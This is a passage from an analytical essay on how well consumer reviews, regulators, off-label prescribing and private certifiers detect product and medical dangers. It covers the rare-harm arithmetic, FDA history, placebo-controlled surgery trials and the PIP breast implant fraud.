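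The 57% figure also gives narrow and wide wins in the tests equal weight and does not separate safety from other kinds of performance. How well reviews reveal a danger depends mainly on how often it causes harm.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a defect harms one user in p. Each user then escapes harm with probability 1 − 1/p. If n users write reviews, and one user's luck does not affect another's, the chance that all of them escape and no review mentions the defect is

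(1 − 1/p)^n.

If a defect harms one user in 10,000 and a product has 500 reviews, the probability that none of the reviewers was harmed is 0.9999^500, or about 95%. The defect can therefore go unreported even if all 500 reviewers are honest and observant.

The same formula gives the number of trouble-free uses needed for reassurance. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/p). When p is large, ln(1 − 1/p) is very close to −1/p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3p. After 3p uses without harm, one can be 95% confident that the risk is below one in p, meaning that a product at least that dangerous would produce such a clean record no more than 5% of the time.

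| Defect harms one user in | Chance that 500 reviews all miss it | Trouble-free uses needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 61% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

A product with 270 ratings, the average in the Amazon study, could at best rule out risks above about 1 in 90.

Real reviews can reveal a defect more or less often than the formula predicts. A customer with a burned hand is probably more likely to write a review than a satisfied one. If harmed users are ten times as likely to write, the chance that 500 reviews miss the one-in-10,000 defect falls from 95% to about 61%. But people who are killed by a product can't review it, and people who fall ill twenty years later seldom know which product to blame.

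Testers can often avoid this problem because they do not have to wait for an accident. A laboratory can fill a room with smoke and see whether the alarm sounds. But it can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Nobody can stage every road hazard, which is why self-driving cars must be driven so many miles to show that they are safe.

### Searching the text for hazards

Reports of danger may be few, but they are often specific, and a computer program can look for them. *Identifying Leading Indicators of Product Recalls from Online Reviews* (Bhat and Culotta, 2017) describes such a program for baby products. Bhat and Culotta built it to help the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which received 85,000 calls to its hotline in the 2015 financial year and issued 410 recalls.

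They trained the program to distinguish 2,010 consumer complaints to the commission from ordinary Amazon reviews. Their first version treated "crib" and "pampers" as signs of danger because so many of the complaints were about cribs and nappies. After they corrected for this, phrases such as "emergency room" and "very dangerous" counted for more.

They then ran the program on 7,318 reviews of 86 products that the commission had recalled. For 45% of the products, it flagged at least one review from before the recall as reporting a hazard. One reviewer had complained about a stroller's front wheel assembly, and the stroller was later recalled for the same fault.

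This is encouraging, but Bhat and Culotta did not report how many products that stayed on sale would also have had a flagged review. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless review in a hundred, a safe product with 50 reviews would have about a 40% chance of at least one flag. The stroller and several similar matches show that some warnings were real, but not how many. The program found no warning for the other 55% of products.

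A useful program also needs high *precision*, the share of its alarms that are genuine. Bhat and Culotta measured a precision of 86% on 448 reviews they had labelled by hand, and the program caught 83% of the hazardous ones. But they had searched for hazardous reviews to include, and 97 of the 448 were hazardous. Hazardous reviews are much rarer in an ordinary batch, so precision is lower there.

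Their figures imply that the program wrongly flagged about 13 of the 351 harmless reviews. Suppose 500 reviews in an ordinary batch of 100,000 describe a real hazard. At the same rates, the program would flag about 410 of those and about 3,700 harmless ones, so only one alarm in ten would be genuine. The true proportion may be higher, because some harmless reviews in the test contained words like "dangerous" and were unusually hard to classify. An earlier keyword search for toy injuries, which Bhat and Culotta cite, did little better than one in ten, with 16 of its 100 top-ranked reviews mentioning an injury.

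Sentiment analysis, which looks for unhappy language, is an even less accurate way to find safety problems in reviews, because most disappointed customers are in no danger. *Study attempts food safety surveillance through text mining* (Food Safety News, 2021) describes a study of more than four million reviews. The researchers' own text-mining methods were right about 77% to 90% of the reviews they ranked highest, compared with 11% to 26% for sentiment analysis.

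Customers also describe hazards in different words from officials. Fuchs, Jadhav and colleagues (2023), in *What's wrong with this product?*, drew up a list of 41 warning words from the European Union's alert system for dangerous goods. About 875,000 of some five million poorly rated electronics reviews contained at least one of these words, far too many for any office to read. Law students read 3,000 reviews and judged that 755 referred to a hazard. The programs that Fuchs and colleagues then tried missed dangers that customers had described in other terms, and mixed up Amazon's Fire products with actual fires. Even the students could not tell for certain from a review whether a product was legally unsafe, because that can depend on technical standards and on circumstances the customer does not mention.

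### Why recalled food can have five stars

Maharana, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting reports of unsafe foods in consumer product reviews*, linked 1.3 million Amazon food reviews to recalls listed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 0.4% of the reviews concerned recalled items. The researchers paid people to read 6,000 reviews that contained words such as "sick" or "rotten", and 352 of these implied an illness, an allergic reaction or a labelling error. Their best program found 71% of such reviews, and 78% of the reviews it flagged were correctly identified.

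Predicting which foods the makers would recall was harder. Intagliata, in *Artificial Intelligence Sniffs Out Unsafe Foods*, says that the programs predicted recalls three-quarters of the time, but the paper's figures of that size measure how well the programs recognised worrying reviews. The researchers also found more than 20,000 reviews containing terms associated with recalls, mostly for foods that had not been recalled, and suggested that more products deserved investigation. Some probably did, but only about 6% of the suspicious-looking reviews that people read for the study implied harm, so most of the 20,000 may not imply harm either.

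Five stars was the most common rating even for recalled foods. One reason is that companies recall food in batches. If *Salmonella* gets into one day's production of a spice, customers who bought it in other months will review uncontaminated jars. Another is that labelling errors and undeclared ingredients are the most common cause of recalls. A biscuit with unlabelled milk is dangerous to someone with a milk allergy, but other customers can enjoy it and rate it highly.

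The average rating hides the few people who were harmed, since a product with 99 five-star reviews and a single one-star review still averages 4.96 stars. There may also be very few reviews to average. Half of the recalled foods had five reviews or fewer, and five reviews that report no problems rule out only harm that affects at least 45% of the people who eat the food.

### Fake reviews

The calculations so far assume that each review comes from somebody who used the product. A fake review adds to the count but reflects no experience with the product. Fake reviews can also change the average quickly. If a product has 100 genuine ratings averaging three stars and the seller buys 100 five-star ratings, the average rises to four.

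The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused the review site Sitejabber of presenting survey answers as if they came from customers who had received their orders. Without those answers, one business would have averaged 2.19 stars, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews*.

Sellers buy reviews because it is profitable. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through Facebook groups. The purchased reviews raised ratings briefly and increased sales substantially. When the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

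An FTC rule published in August 2024 forbids fake reviews, rewards that depend on what a reviewer says, and the suppression of negative reviews. Insiders who review their own company's products must disclose the connection. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. The ban on suppression may matter most for safety, because a deleted report of a burning charger can't warn anyone, while an investigator's program can still find one buried under a thousand fake five-star reviews.

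Enforcement began slowly. By late December 2025 the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, which mainly concerned false promises of earnings, according to DLA Piper (2025). That month it sent warning letters to ten companies. In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews that its employees had written. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but the FTC required the company and its owners to pay only $750,000 because they could not pay the rest.

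A much larger settlement followed in November, when the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that the order prohibits Shein from suppressing negative reviews. The allegations also covered delivery times and the origin of its cotton, so the sum does not show what misleading reviews alone would cost a company. Shein did not admit liability.

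Language models make it easy to produce thousands of reviews that do not repeat one another, but the enforcement cases of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence of how common this is. The campaign group Truth in Advertising, in *FTC Takes TruHeight's Growth Claims Down a Few Pegs*, attributes TruHeight's fabricated reviews to "employees or AI chatbots". The FTC's narrower complaint alleged that employees wrote the reviews on the company's website, while automated accounts posted software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages.

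The FTC has also retreated from pursuing the makers of writing tools. In December 2025 it set aside its earlier order against Rytr, an AI company, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It can still pursue the businesses that post or buy the reviews. Websites could accept reviews only from verified purchasers. This would block machine-generated reviews posted without a purchase, but not reviews from real customers who had promised five stars in return for a free product or a discount, an offer that the FTC says TruHeight made.

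### Using reviews as alarms

Reviews therefore seem better at warning of a possible hazard than at certifying that a product is safe, because even thousands of good reviews cannot rule out a rare defect. A single report of a burning charger can justify an inspection. Someone still has to check such reports, as New York City's health department tried to do for restaurants.

*Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases* (Harrison, Jorder and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that screened about 294,000 Yelp reviews of New York City restaurants between July 2012 and March 2013 and flagged 893 for an epidemiologist to read. Of these, 499 (56%) were consistent with food poisoning. The false alarms included reviews by customers who wrote that they had not got sick. Of the 468 reviews that described a recent or possibly recent illness, only 15 matched a complaint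 to the city's 311 line.

Staff set aside most cases in which only one person was ill, asked the other reviewers for interviews, and spoke to 27 of them. They found three outbreaks, with 16 illnesses, that the department had not known about. Inspectors found several violations at each restaurant, including bare-hand contact with ready-to-eat food at two of them and live cockroaches at the third.

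Investigators could not have established any of this from the reviews alone. They had to ask what else people had eaten in the previous three days and whether those who fell ill lived together, since they might have infected one another. Even then, they never identified the germs responsible. The work took a lot of staff time for three outbreaks, and inspectors had already made a routine visit to one of the restaurants two days after the meal. Still, most complaints to the 311 line do not reveal an outbreak either. Of the roughly 3,000 food poisoning complaints it receives each year, about 1% turn out to be part of one.

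Interviews matter partly because people often blame the wrong meal. Sadilek, Caty and colleagues (2018), in *Machine-learned epidemiology*, used anonymous search and location data to find restaurants whose visitors later searched for signs of food poisoning. In 38% of cases, the restaurant that probably made people ill was not the last one they had visited. Restaurants the system picked were 3.1 times as likely to fail an inspection as those picked by existing methods. No single diner had the whole pattern, so this was roughly what Hayek meant by dispersed knowledge, but inspectors still had to visit the kitchens.

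Online reports can sometimes help customers before officials act. On 21 August 2015, iwaspoisoned.com, a website where diners report suspected food poisoning, received three reports about a Chipotle restaurant in Simi Valley, California. Two days later it received 37. *A Platform for Crowdsourced Foodborne Illness Surveillance* (Quade and Nsoesie, 2017) presents this as a cluster that the site detected before the health department's press release. However, Quade founded the site, and the paper's examples were chosen after the outbreaks were known. A health department may also know about an outbreak well before it issues a press release. Even so, customers who read the reports could choose to eat elsewhere without waiting for an investigation.

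Reviews can warn buyers directly when a hazard is common, acts quickly and is easy to trace. They can also offer some reassurance about such hazards, because 300 honest reviews would almost certainly reveal a defect that harmed one user in fifty. Slow or rare hazards need an investigator, and some places lack a responsive one. *Developing Causality and Severity Assessment Frameworks for Food Safety Signals*, which uses data from an Indian suburb, observes that regulators there seldom respond to complaints and that unfiltered reports add noise that hinders their work.

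Users' posts might fill gaps in official reporting systems. According to *Waldo*, a paper on finding reports of harm in online posts, manufacturers submit up to 98% of the reports that regulators receive about harm from medical devices. A patient's post can reach an agency without going through the company that sold the device.

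## Medicines and surgery: official approval beside doctors' own judgement

Doctors in the United States use some treatments that a government agency has studied in detail and others that no agency has studied. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for a stated use. Once the drug is on sale, doctors may prescribe it for other uses, which is known as *off-label* prescribing. A surgeon who invents an operation needs no agency's approval for the operation itself. Some economists who distrust the FDA treat these two exceptions as evidence of what medicine would be like without it.

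### How each treatment reaches a patient

A new drug takes the longest route to approval. The company tests the substance in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for trials on people. Early trials mainly test safety and dose. Later trials usually assign patients at random to get either the drug or a placebo (a dummy pill) or existing treatment, so the groups should differ in little else. FDA reviewers then study the results. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains that "safe" means a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use, even if it has side effects.

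A doctor who prescribes the drug off-label only has to judge that it suits the patient. The patient may have a different disease from the one on the label, or may be a child when the trials included only adults. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* notes that the FDA has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine, and that more than half of cancer drug use is off-label. To add the new use to the label, the company must apply again, usually with new trials of effectiveness.

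Surgeons perform about 64 million procedures a year in the United States, from pulling teeth to open-heart surgery, and no state or federal agency approves new procedures. *Explaining the Absence of Surgical Procedure Regulation* (Darrow, 2017) describes the controls that do exist. States license surgeons and can discipline them. Private boards certify specialists, and each hospital decides which operations a surgeon may perform. The FDA regulates the anaesthetics and instruments, and patients can sue afterwards.

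### The 1962 rule

US law has required companies to show that a drug works since 1962. Under the previous law, passed in 1938, a company sent the FDA evidence that a drug was safe and could sell it unless the agency rejected it within sixty days. Hardly anyone supervised tests on patients.

Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, describes how this system barely coped with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked its sale because she thought the company had not tested it adequately. But the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research, and 1,200 American doctors had received thalidomide tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, and ten babies were born with deformities.

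Congress then gave the FDA control over human trials and required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of effectiveness. The paperwork grew. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 73 pages for a cough medicine in 1948 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. The stricter control of testing responded more directly to what had gone wrong.

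### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt to assess whether the new rule was worth having. He reasoned that if companies had been selling useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have bought a lot of each new drug at first and less once they learned that it did not work. According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated demand for new drugs shortly after launch and again four years later, and found little difference. He concluded that doctors had wasted little money on ineffective drugs, so the rule could not save them much.

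The law's costs appeared to exceed its benefits. Peltzman counted an average of 42 new chemical entities a year (drugs based on a substance not sold before) from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He also found that initial demand for new drugs had fallen, which he attributed to the law's limits on what companies could tell doctors. Existing drugs cost more because they faced fewer new competitors. He estimated that the law saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million through fewer drugs and less information and about $50 million through weaker competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

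Peltzman's critics at the FDA replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline by modelling how innovation responded to growth in demand, and he thought the agency's list of important drugs was subjective. Research productivity also fell in Britain during the same years, but by less, so the American law probably explains only part of the fall in the United States.

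Senator Gaylord Nelson raised a more damaging criticism when he questioned Peltzman at a hearing in 1973. Nelson asked whether Peltzman thought market demand determined a drug's scientific value. Peltzman said no, but argued that if a drug was a real advance, somebody ought to be buying it. Peltzman's method depends on doctors being able to find out within four years that a drug is useless, which is doubtful for a credence good.

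Suppose 60% of patients with some complaint recover without treatment. A doctor who gives 20 of them a worthless drug has a 25% chance of seeing 14 or more recover, and may conclude that it works. A trial would need about 350 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real improvement from 60% to 70%. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* makes the same point about trying drugs for new uses, where one prescriber may see too few cases to distinguish the drug's effect from a placebo effect or natural recovery. We would therefore expect steady demand for many drugs that do not work, as well as for those that do.

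Peltzman was more tentative about safety, since nobody knew how many disasters the law would prevent. An economist on the staff of a government review panel later thought it impossible to judge firmly whether the law had helped consumers overall.

### Why officials prefer to wait

Alexander Tabarrok (2000), in *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing*, argues that the FDA is too cautious because wrongly approved drugs have more visible victims than delayed ones. He quotes Richard Merrill, its former chief lawyer, who said that no FDA official had ever faced public criticism for refusing to allow a drug. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, could not find one congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug. Hearings into approvals had been so frequent that his staff did not try to count them.

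Seidman tells a story that fits this account. FDA staff told him that one official, who distrusted everything the drug companies said, had been able to block new heart medicines, and that the agency approved none between 1968 and 1972. When managers transferred reviewers to speed up reviews, associates of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called the change a threat to public health. Congress held hearings on the transfers, which critics called a purge. A later investigation found that managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods against reviewers who were hostile to the industry, but not that the industry controlled the agency.

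The incentive is weaker for some diseases than for others. People with AIDS in the 1980s knew that they were ill and which drugs the FDA was holding up. They organised protests, and the agency sped up some approvals in response. Officials also face pressure from industry to approve drugs. Nader told a Senate hearing that the industry's influence was a thousand times greater than that of consumer groups. The hearings alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the FDA's standards are too strict.

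### How much harm did delay do?

Alexander Tabarrok reports that approval took seven months on average before the 1962 law and 8.9 years in 1990–96. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the later figure includes the years of human trials and the earlier one covers only the time after the company applied to sell the drug. Still, the trials that the law requires do cause delay, and drugs often reached European patients first.

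Dale Gieringer, whose estimates Tabarrok cites, thought the FDA's extra strictness compared with foreign regulators prevented perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade, while its delays led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths. He urged caution because the data were uncertain. Much of the argument concerned beta blockers, heart drugs that were available in Britain before the United States. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

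Practolol also shows how such an estimate can go wrong. It damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. Other beta blockers protected the heart without causing this damage, so Wardell may well have been right about the class of drugs even though practolol was a poor choice.

Britain had drug regulators too, so the comparison is evidence that the FDA could have been quicker, but it is little evidence about having no approval at all. Wardell wanted to keep regulation, but with drugs released earlier and monitored more closely afterwards. In 1974 he told senators that the FDA had improved markedly. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA now usually approves new drugs before its European counterpart. The old estimates of deaths from delay are therefore a poor guide to the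 present.

Delay can still do harm in an emergency. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that the rapid approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits to health and the wider economy. He adds that people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to untested ones outside the FDA's control. If he is right, slow approval can itself put people at risk.

### Alexander Tabarrok's argument from off-label use

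Tabarrok asks why the law lets doctors judge every new use of an old drug if they cannot be trusted to judge whether a new drug works. This is his main argument, and it does not depend on estimates of delay. Marginal Revolution's *Surgery is Not FDA Regulated* (2024) makes the point more positively: off-label prescribing shows what medicine might look like if the FDA checked only safety.

In that world, as Tabarrok describes it, a doctor notices an unexpected effect, others test it, and journals publish the results. Expert panels then add the new use to reference books, which many insurers consult before they pay. On average, one such book recognised new uses two and a half years before the FDA did.

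His best example is propranolol, a beta blocker first approved for irregular heartbeat. Doctors found that it relieved angina, and then that patients who also had migraines got fewer of them. Large studies suggested that two related drugs could cut deaths after a heart attack by 40%. Americans could not get either drug, so their doctors prescribed propranolol off-label instead. Their freedom to do so probably saved many lives, and they were relying on good evidence that the FDA had not yet acted on.

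### What is behind most off-label prescriptions

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley and colleagues, 2006) classified each combination of drug and diagnosis for 160 commonly prescribed drugs, using a 2001 national survey of doctors. About 21% of uses were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support (margin of error 61% to 84%), so about 15% of all uses were both off-label and poorly supported. These results contradict Tabarrok's claim that off-label uses "typically have extensive scientific support". The anticonvulsant gabapentin had the highest off-label share, at 83%.

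If journals and reference books substituted for the FDA as well as Tabarrok thinks, most off-label prescriptions should have had stronger evidence than this. A treatment with little evidence may still work, and doctors may have good reasons to try one, since some patients have already tried every approved treatment.

Some doctors also don't know which uses the FDA has examined. UChicago Medicine's *Off-label use* describes a national survey in which doctors correctly identified the approval status of just over half the pairings of a drug and a use they were asked about. New uses can also spread faster than research on them. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (2025) cites a finding that off-label use made up as much as 43% of prescriptions within six months of a drug's approval. Few doctors could have learned much about those uses from published trials in that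 time.

Whether weak evidence leads to harm is a separate question. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, followed 46,021 patients in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2010. Their doctors' electronic records stated what each drug was for. As HMP Global Learning Network reports, 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence. Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on drugs prescribed off-label and 12.5 on drugs prescribed for approved uses. If off-label use caused the whole difference, that would be one extra adverse event for about every 116 people treated off-label for a year.

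The researchers then adjusted for differences between the patients and split the off-label prescriptions by strength of evidence:

| Type of use | Risk of an adverse event compared with approved use |
|---|---|
| All off-label use | 44% higher |
| Off-label, without strong evidence | 54% higher |
| Off-label, with strong evidence | 10% higher, which could be chance |

This supports part of Tabarrok's case. When there was good evidence for a use, patients seemed about as safe without the FDA's approval of that use as with it. The extra harm occurred mainly where the evidence was weak.

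Other differences between patients could explain some of the gap. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* quotes an outside researcher who thought patients treated off-label were probably already more vulnerable, which may be why companies had left them out of trials. McGill University's *BEWARE* reports that patients on eight or more drugs had over five times the risk of those on one or two. The study also counted only harms, not benefits, and a cancer patient might reasonably accept a higher risk of side effects for a chance of living longer.

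### Maxwell Tabarrok's argument from surgery

In *Surgery works well without the FDA*, Maxwell Tabarrok wanted a comparison that defenders of the FDA could not dismiss as easily as cars or computers. He had been arguing with another blogger, Alex Telford, who pointed out that about 90% of drugs entering human trials prove less safe or effective than existing ones. Tabarrok replied that companies would not release the failures because that would ruin their brands. Telford answered that an engineer can test an oven in a laboratory, but a drug company has to find out from patients what its drug does.

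Surgery has the same difficulty, and in some ways it is worse, because the customer is unconscious and the result depends on the surgeon's skill that day. Yet Tabarrok thinks surgery does well. Over 25 years, organ transplant recipients gained 2.3 million life-years compared with similar patients on the waiting list. The death rate after a standard operation for pancreatic cancer fell from 2.9% to 1.5% between 2006 and 2012. In Scotland, the death rate among emergency surgery patients fell by more than two-thirds between 1997 and 2016. He credits competition, insurers, hospital lawyers and ethics boards with keeping surgeons in check.

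His figures are good evidence that surgeons have made operations safer, but weaker evidence that they choose the right operations, because a useless operation can also become safer. He also quotes a claim that surgery accounts for 13% of the world's disability-adjusted life years, but these measure health lost to illness and early death, not health gained from treatment.

### Operations compared with a sham

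The most direct way to find out whether an operation works is to compare it with a fake one. In the fake operation, the patient has an anaesthetic and usually an incision, but the surgeon leaves out the step that is supposed to help. If these patients do as well as those who had the real operation, that step probably does little.

Wartolowska, Judge and colleagues (2014), in *Use of placebo controls in the evaluation of surgery*, searched medical databases up to November 2013 and found 53 trials comparing surgery with a placebo. Patients in the placebo group improved in 39 of them. In 27 trials, about half, surgery did no better than the placebo, and where it did better the advantage was generally small. Probst, Grummich and colleagues (2016), in *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery*, used a narrower definition and found ten trials, eight of which did not show that surgery was better than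 the placebo.

Researchers are more likely to run a placebo-controlled trial of an operation when they already doubt it, and nobody would give a sham operation to a patient with a burst appendix, so these trials don't show that half of all surgery is useless. The trials that Wartolowska and colleagues found did not involve opening the skull, chest or abdomen. A small trial can also miss a real benefit. But surgeons had thought many of these operations worth doing, and their own experience had not shown them which ones worked no better than a placebo.

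A newer review suggests that the placebo itself has less effect. *Use of Placebo and Nonoperative Control Groups in Surgical Trials* (2022) compared 31 trials that used a sham operation with 38 that used no operation, and found that surgery's average advantage was about the same in both. Many patients in the placebo groups may therefore have got better because their condition improved by itself. Such improvement makes it hard for a surgeon to learn from experience whether an operation works. The type of trial did matter for some procedures. Vertebroplasty, in which a doctor injects cement into a broken bone in the spine, looked significantly less effective in trials that used a sham.

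Maxwell Tabarrok expected reputation to stop companies from selling duds, but a company can avoid selling a dud only if it knows that it has one, and somebody has to pay to find out. Usually nobody pays for this in surgery, which helps explain the small number of trials. Darrow explains that a drug company can recover the cost of a trial from worldwide sales, while a surgeon who proves that an operation works cannot charge everyone else who performs it. The surgeon has the same problem as the robotaxi passenger. Since 1996, American law has also barred patent holders from enforcing most patents on surgical methods against surgeons and hospitals.

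Darrow gives the example of an operation for a bony lump on the heel, which doctors have written about since 1928. A 2012 review found 876 articles, of which only 15 had usable results for at least ten patients. None of the 15 described a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated them all as low or very low quality. Randomised trials of surgery are harder to run than trials of pills, but Darrow thinks most obstacles can be overcome, for instance by randomly assigning patients to surgeons who prefer different methods.

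### Which harms doctors notice by themselves

Two drug disasters of the 1980s and 1990s suggest when doctors can detect a danger using their professional judgement. Both involved FDA-approved drugs, and in both cases officials and campaigners blamed off-label use.

The first concerned encainide and flecainide, which suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors gave them to people who had survived heart attacks, on the theory that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. The FDA approved the drugs because they suppressed the beats, without requiring proof that patients lived longer. In 1989 a government-funded randomised trial found that the drugs caused cardiac arrest. About 800,000 people were taking these or similar drugs, and tens of thousands may have died, according to one disputed estimate.

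The other was fen-phen, an off-label combination of two diet drugs. In 1997 doctors at the Mayo Clinic reported 24 cases of heart-valve disease in women who had taken it. The companies withdrew the dangerous ingredient, fenfluramine, within months. The FDA had approved fenfluramine in 1973 and had not detected the problem.

The cases probably differ in how unusual the harm was. Diseased heart valves in women taking diet pills are surprising enough that two dozen cases can make a doctor suspicious. But when a patient who has already had a heart attack dies of cardiac arrest, the doctor has no reason to blame the patient's medication. When an outcome is this common, even thousands of attentive doctors may not detect a drug's effect until someone compares patients who took it with similar patients who did not.

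The same reasoning applies to benefits. Doctors could see without a trial that insulin worked, because patients who would have died recovered. But without a trial they can't see that a treatment lowers the death rate from 10% to 8%, although it would save 20,000 lives across a million patients.

A trial funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a research agency with no power to approve or ban drugs, revealed what encainide was doing. Neither the FDA's reviewers nor the prescribing doctors had discovered it. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* argues that testing before sale is valuable but should be voluntary and competitive. The heart trial shows that good testing need not come from the regulator, but it does not show that enough testing would happen if the law stopped requiring it, and the record of surgery suggests that it would not.

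### What the two exceptions borrow from the rules

A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label already knows its usual dose, its common side effects and some of its dangerous interactions, thanks to the trials for its first use. Without an approval rule, companies might publish less of this information. Seidman cites testimony that drug firms made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where regulation was lighter, than in the United States.

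Even this borrowed information only partly covers safety in the new use. The FDA weighs risk against benefit for each use, so a side effect that is acceptable in a cancer drug may be unacceptable in a treatment for athlete's foot. Nobody has officially decided that a drug is safe enough for an off-label use, so off-label use is not quite the safety-only system that Alexander Tabarrok takes it for.

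Surgery is not regulated in the same way as drugs, but it is far from a free market. The state forbids unlicensed people to operate, so its binding judgement is about the surgeon instead of the operation. Milton Friedman's proposal to let uncertified doctors work would remove that judgement too, and Tabarrok's evidence does not show what would happen then. Implants and instruments come under device rules, which have their own weaknesses.

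A bad drug can also spread harm faster than a bad surgical technique, because a factory can supply millions of people in a year, while a surgeon's mistake harms his own patients first and others must learn the technique before they can repeat it. One commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's article added that surgeons usually find out soon whether an operation has gone wrong, whereas harm from a medicine can take years to appear. The commenter also feared that another thalidomide would make people distrust doctors and vaccines generally. These are good reasons to be stricter with drugs than with operations, though they justify checks on safety more clearly than the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness.

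Robertson's *The Tip of the Iceberg* makes a legal version of the defenders' case. It examines seven arguments for letting companies promote off-label uses and concludes that, if valid, they would undermine the whole system of approval before sale. Robertson sees this as a reason to reject the arguments, while Alexander Tabarrok would welcome the result. Both see an inconsistency in the law, but we can't tell from that alone which part of the law should change.

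In the 1970s Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits suggested releasing some drugs early, once companies had shown they were reasonably safe, but only to approved doctors and for approved purposes while evidence of effectiveness accumulated. Seidman doubted that this would end the dispute. Officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit, but earlier and with less evidence. Robyn Tamblyn, who worked on the Quebec study, wants electronic records to track why doctors prescribe each drug and what happens to the patient. Such records would pool experience that individual doctors cannot interpret alone. But sicker patients would still tend to get different drugs from healthier ones, and only random assignment deals with that reliably.

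## Breast implants: a certifier chosen and paid by the manufacturer

Surgeons may try a new operation without an agency's approval, but most of the implants they use need approval before sale. In the United States the FDA gives it. In the European Union (EU) a private company usually decides, and the implant's maker chooses and pays that company.

The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with silicone meant for industrial use, and its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, did not find out.

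### How a notified body works

The EU calls these private certifiers *notified bodies*, because national governments select them and notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. EU law sorts medical devices into four classes by risk, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Most devices in the lowest class, such as sticking plasters, need only *self-certification*, in which the maker declares that the product meets the legal standard. For riskier devices, including breast implants, the maker needs a notified body's certificate before it can attach the CE mark and sell the product.

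A notified body mainly checks a company's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making the product and handling complaints. For the riskiest devices, its auditors also study a file describing the design and the evidence that the device is safe. Afterwards they visit the factory periodically to see whether it still follows the procedures.

A manufacturer may apply to any notified body that a member state has designated for its type of device, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. There were 51 notified bodies for medical devices in late 2025. They are private companies that compete for customers, as UL and its rivals do. Unlike UL's mark on most appliances, their certificates are legally required before sale, so these companies carry out the EU's pre-market approval.

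### What TÜV Rheinland saw at PIP

In 1997 TÜV Rheinland began certifying PIP, whose factory was near Toulon. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, so TÜV also had to examine the design file. The file named a medical-grade gel from an American supplier. PIP bought some of that gel but filled many implants with a cheaper gel it mixed itself from industrial silicone.

TÜV's auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They looked at PIP's procedures and the paperwork PIP showed them, but did not search its purchase records or analyse the gel in finished implants. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told police he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from TÜV. Employees removed the evidence before each visit, which was easy because they knew the date.

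A chemical test of finished implants would probably have exposed the fraud. If half the implants contained the wrong gel, testing five at random would have given a laboratory a 97% chance of finding at least one. The fault was much easier to detect than a rare defect, because it was common and a laboratory could recognise it without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

The FDA had already inspected the factory in 2000, because PIP wanted to sell implants filled with salt water in the United States, and had sent the company a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults. The inspectors were not checking silicone gel, so they did not uncover the fraud either, but the letter gave European authorities a reason to look more closely.

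### Who found the industrial silicone

French surgeons eventually reported that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. The French agency for medicines and devices sent inspectors to the factory in March 2010. They found the industrial silicone, and the agency took the implants off the market. PIP collapsed the same month, and a French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

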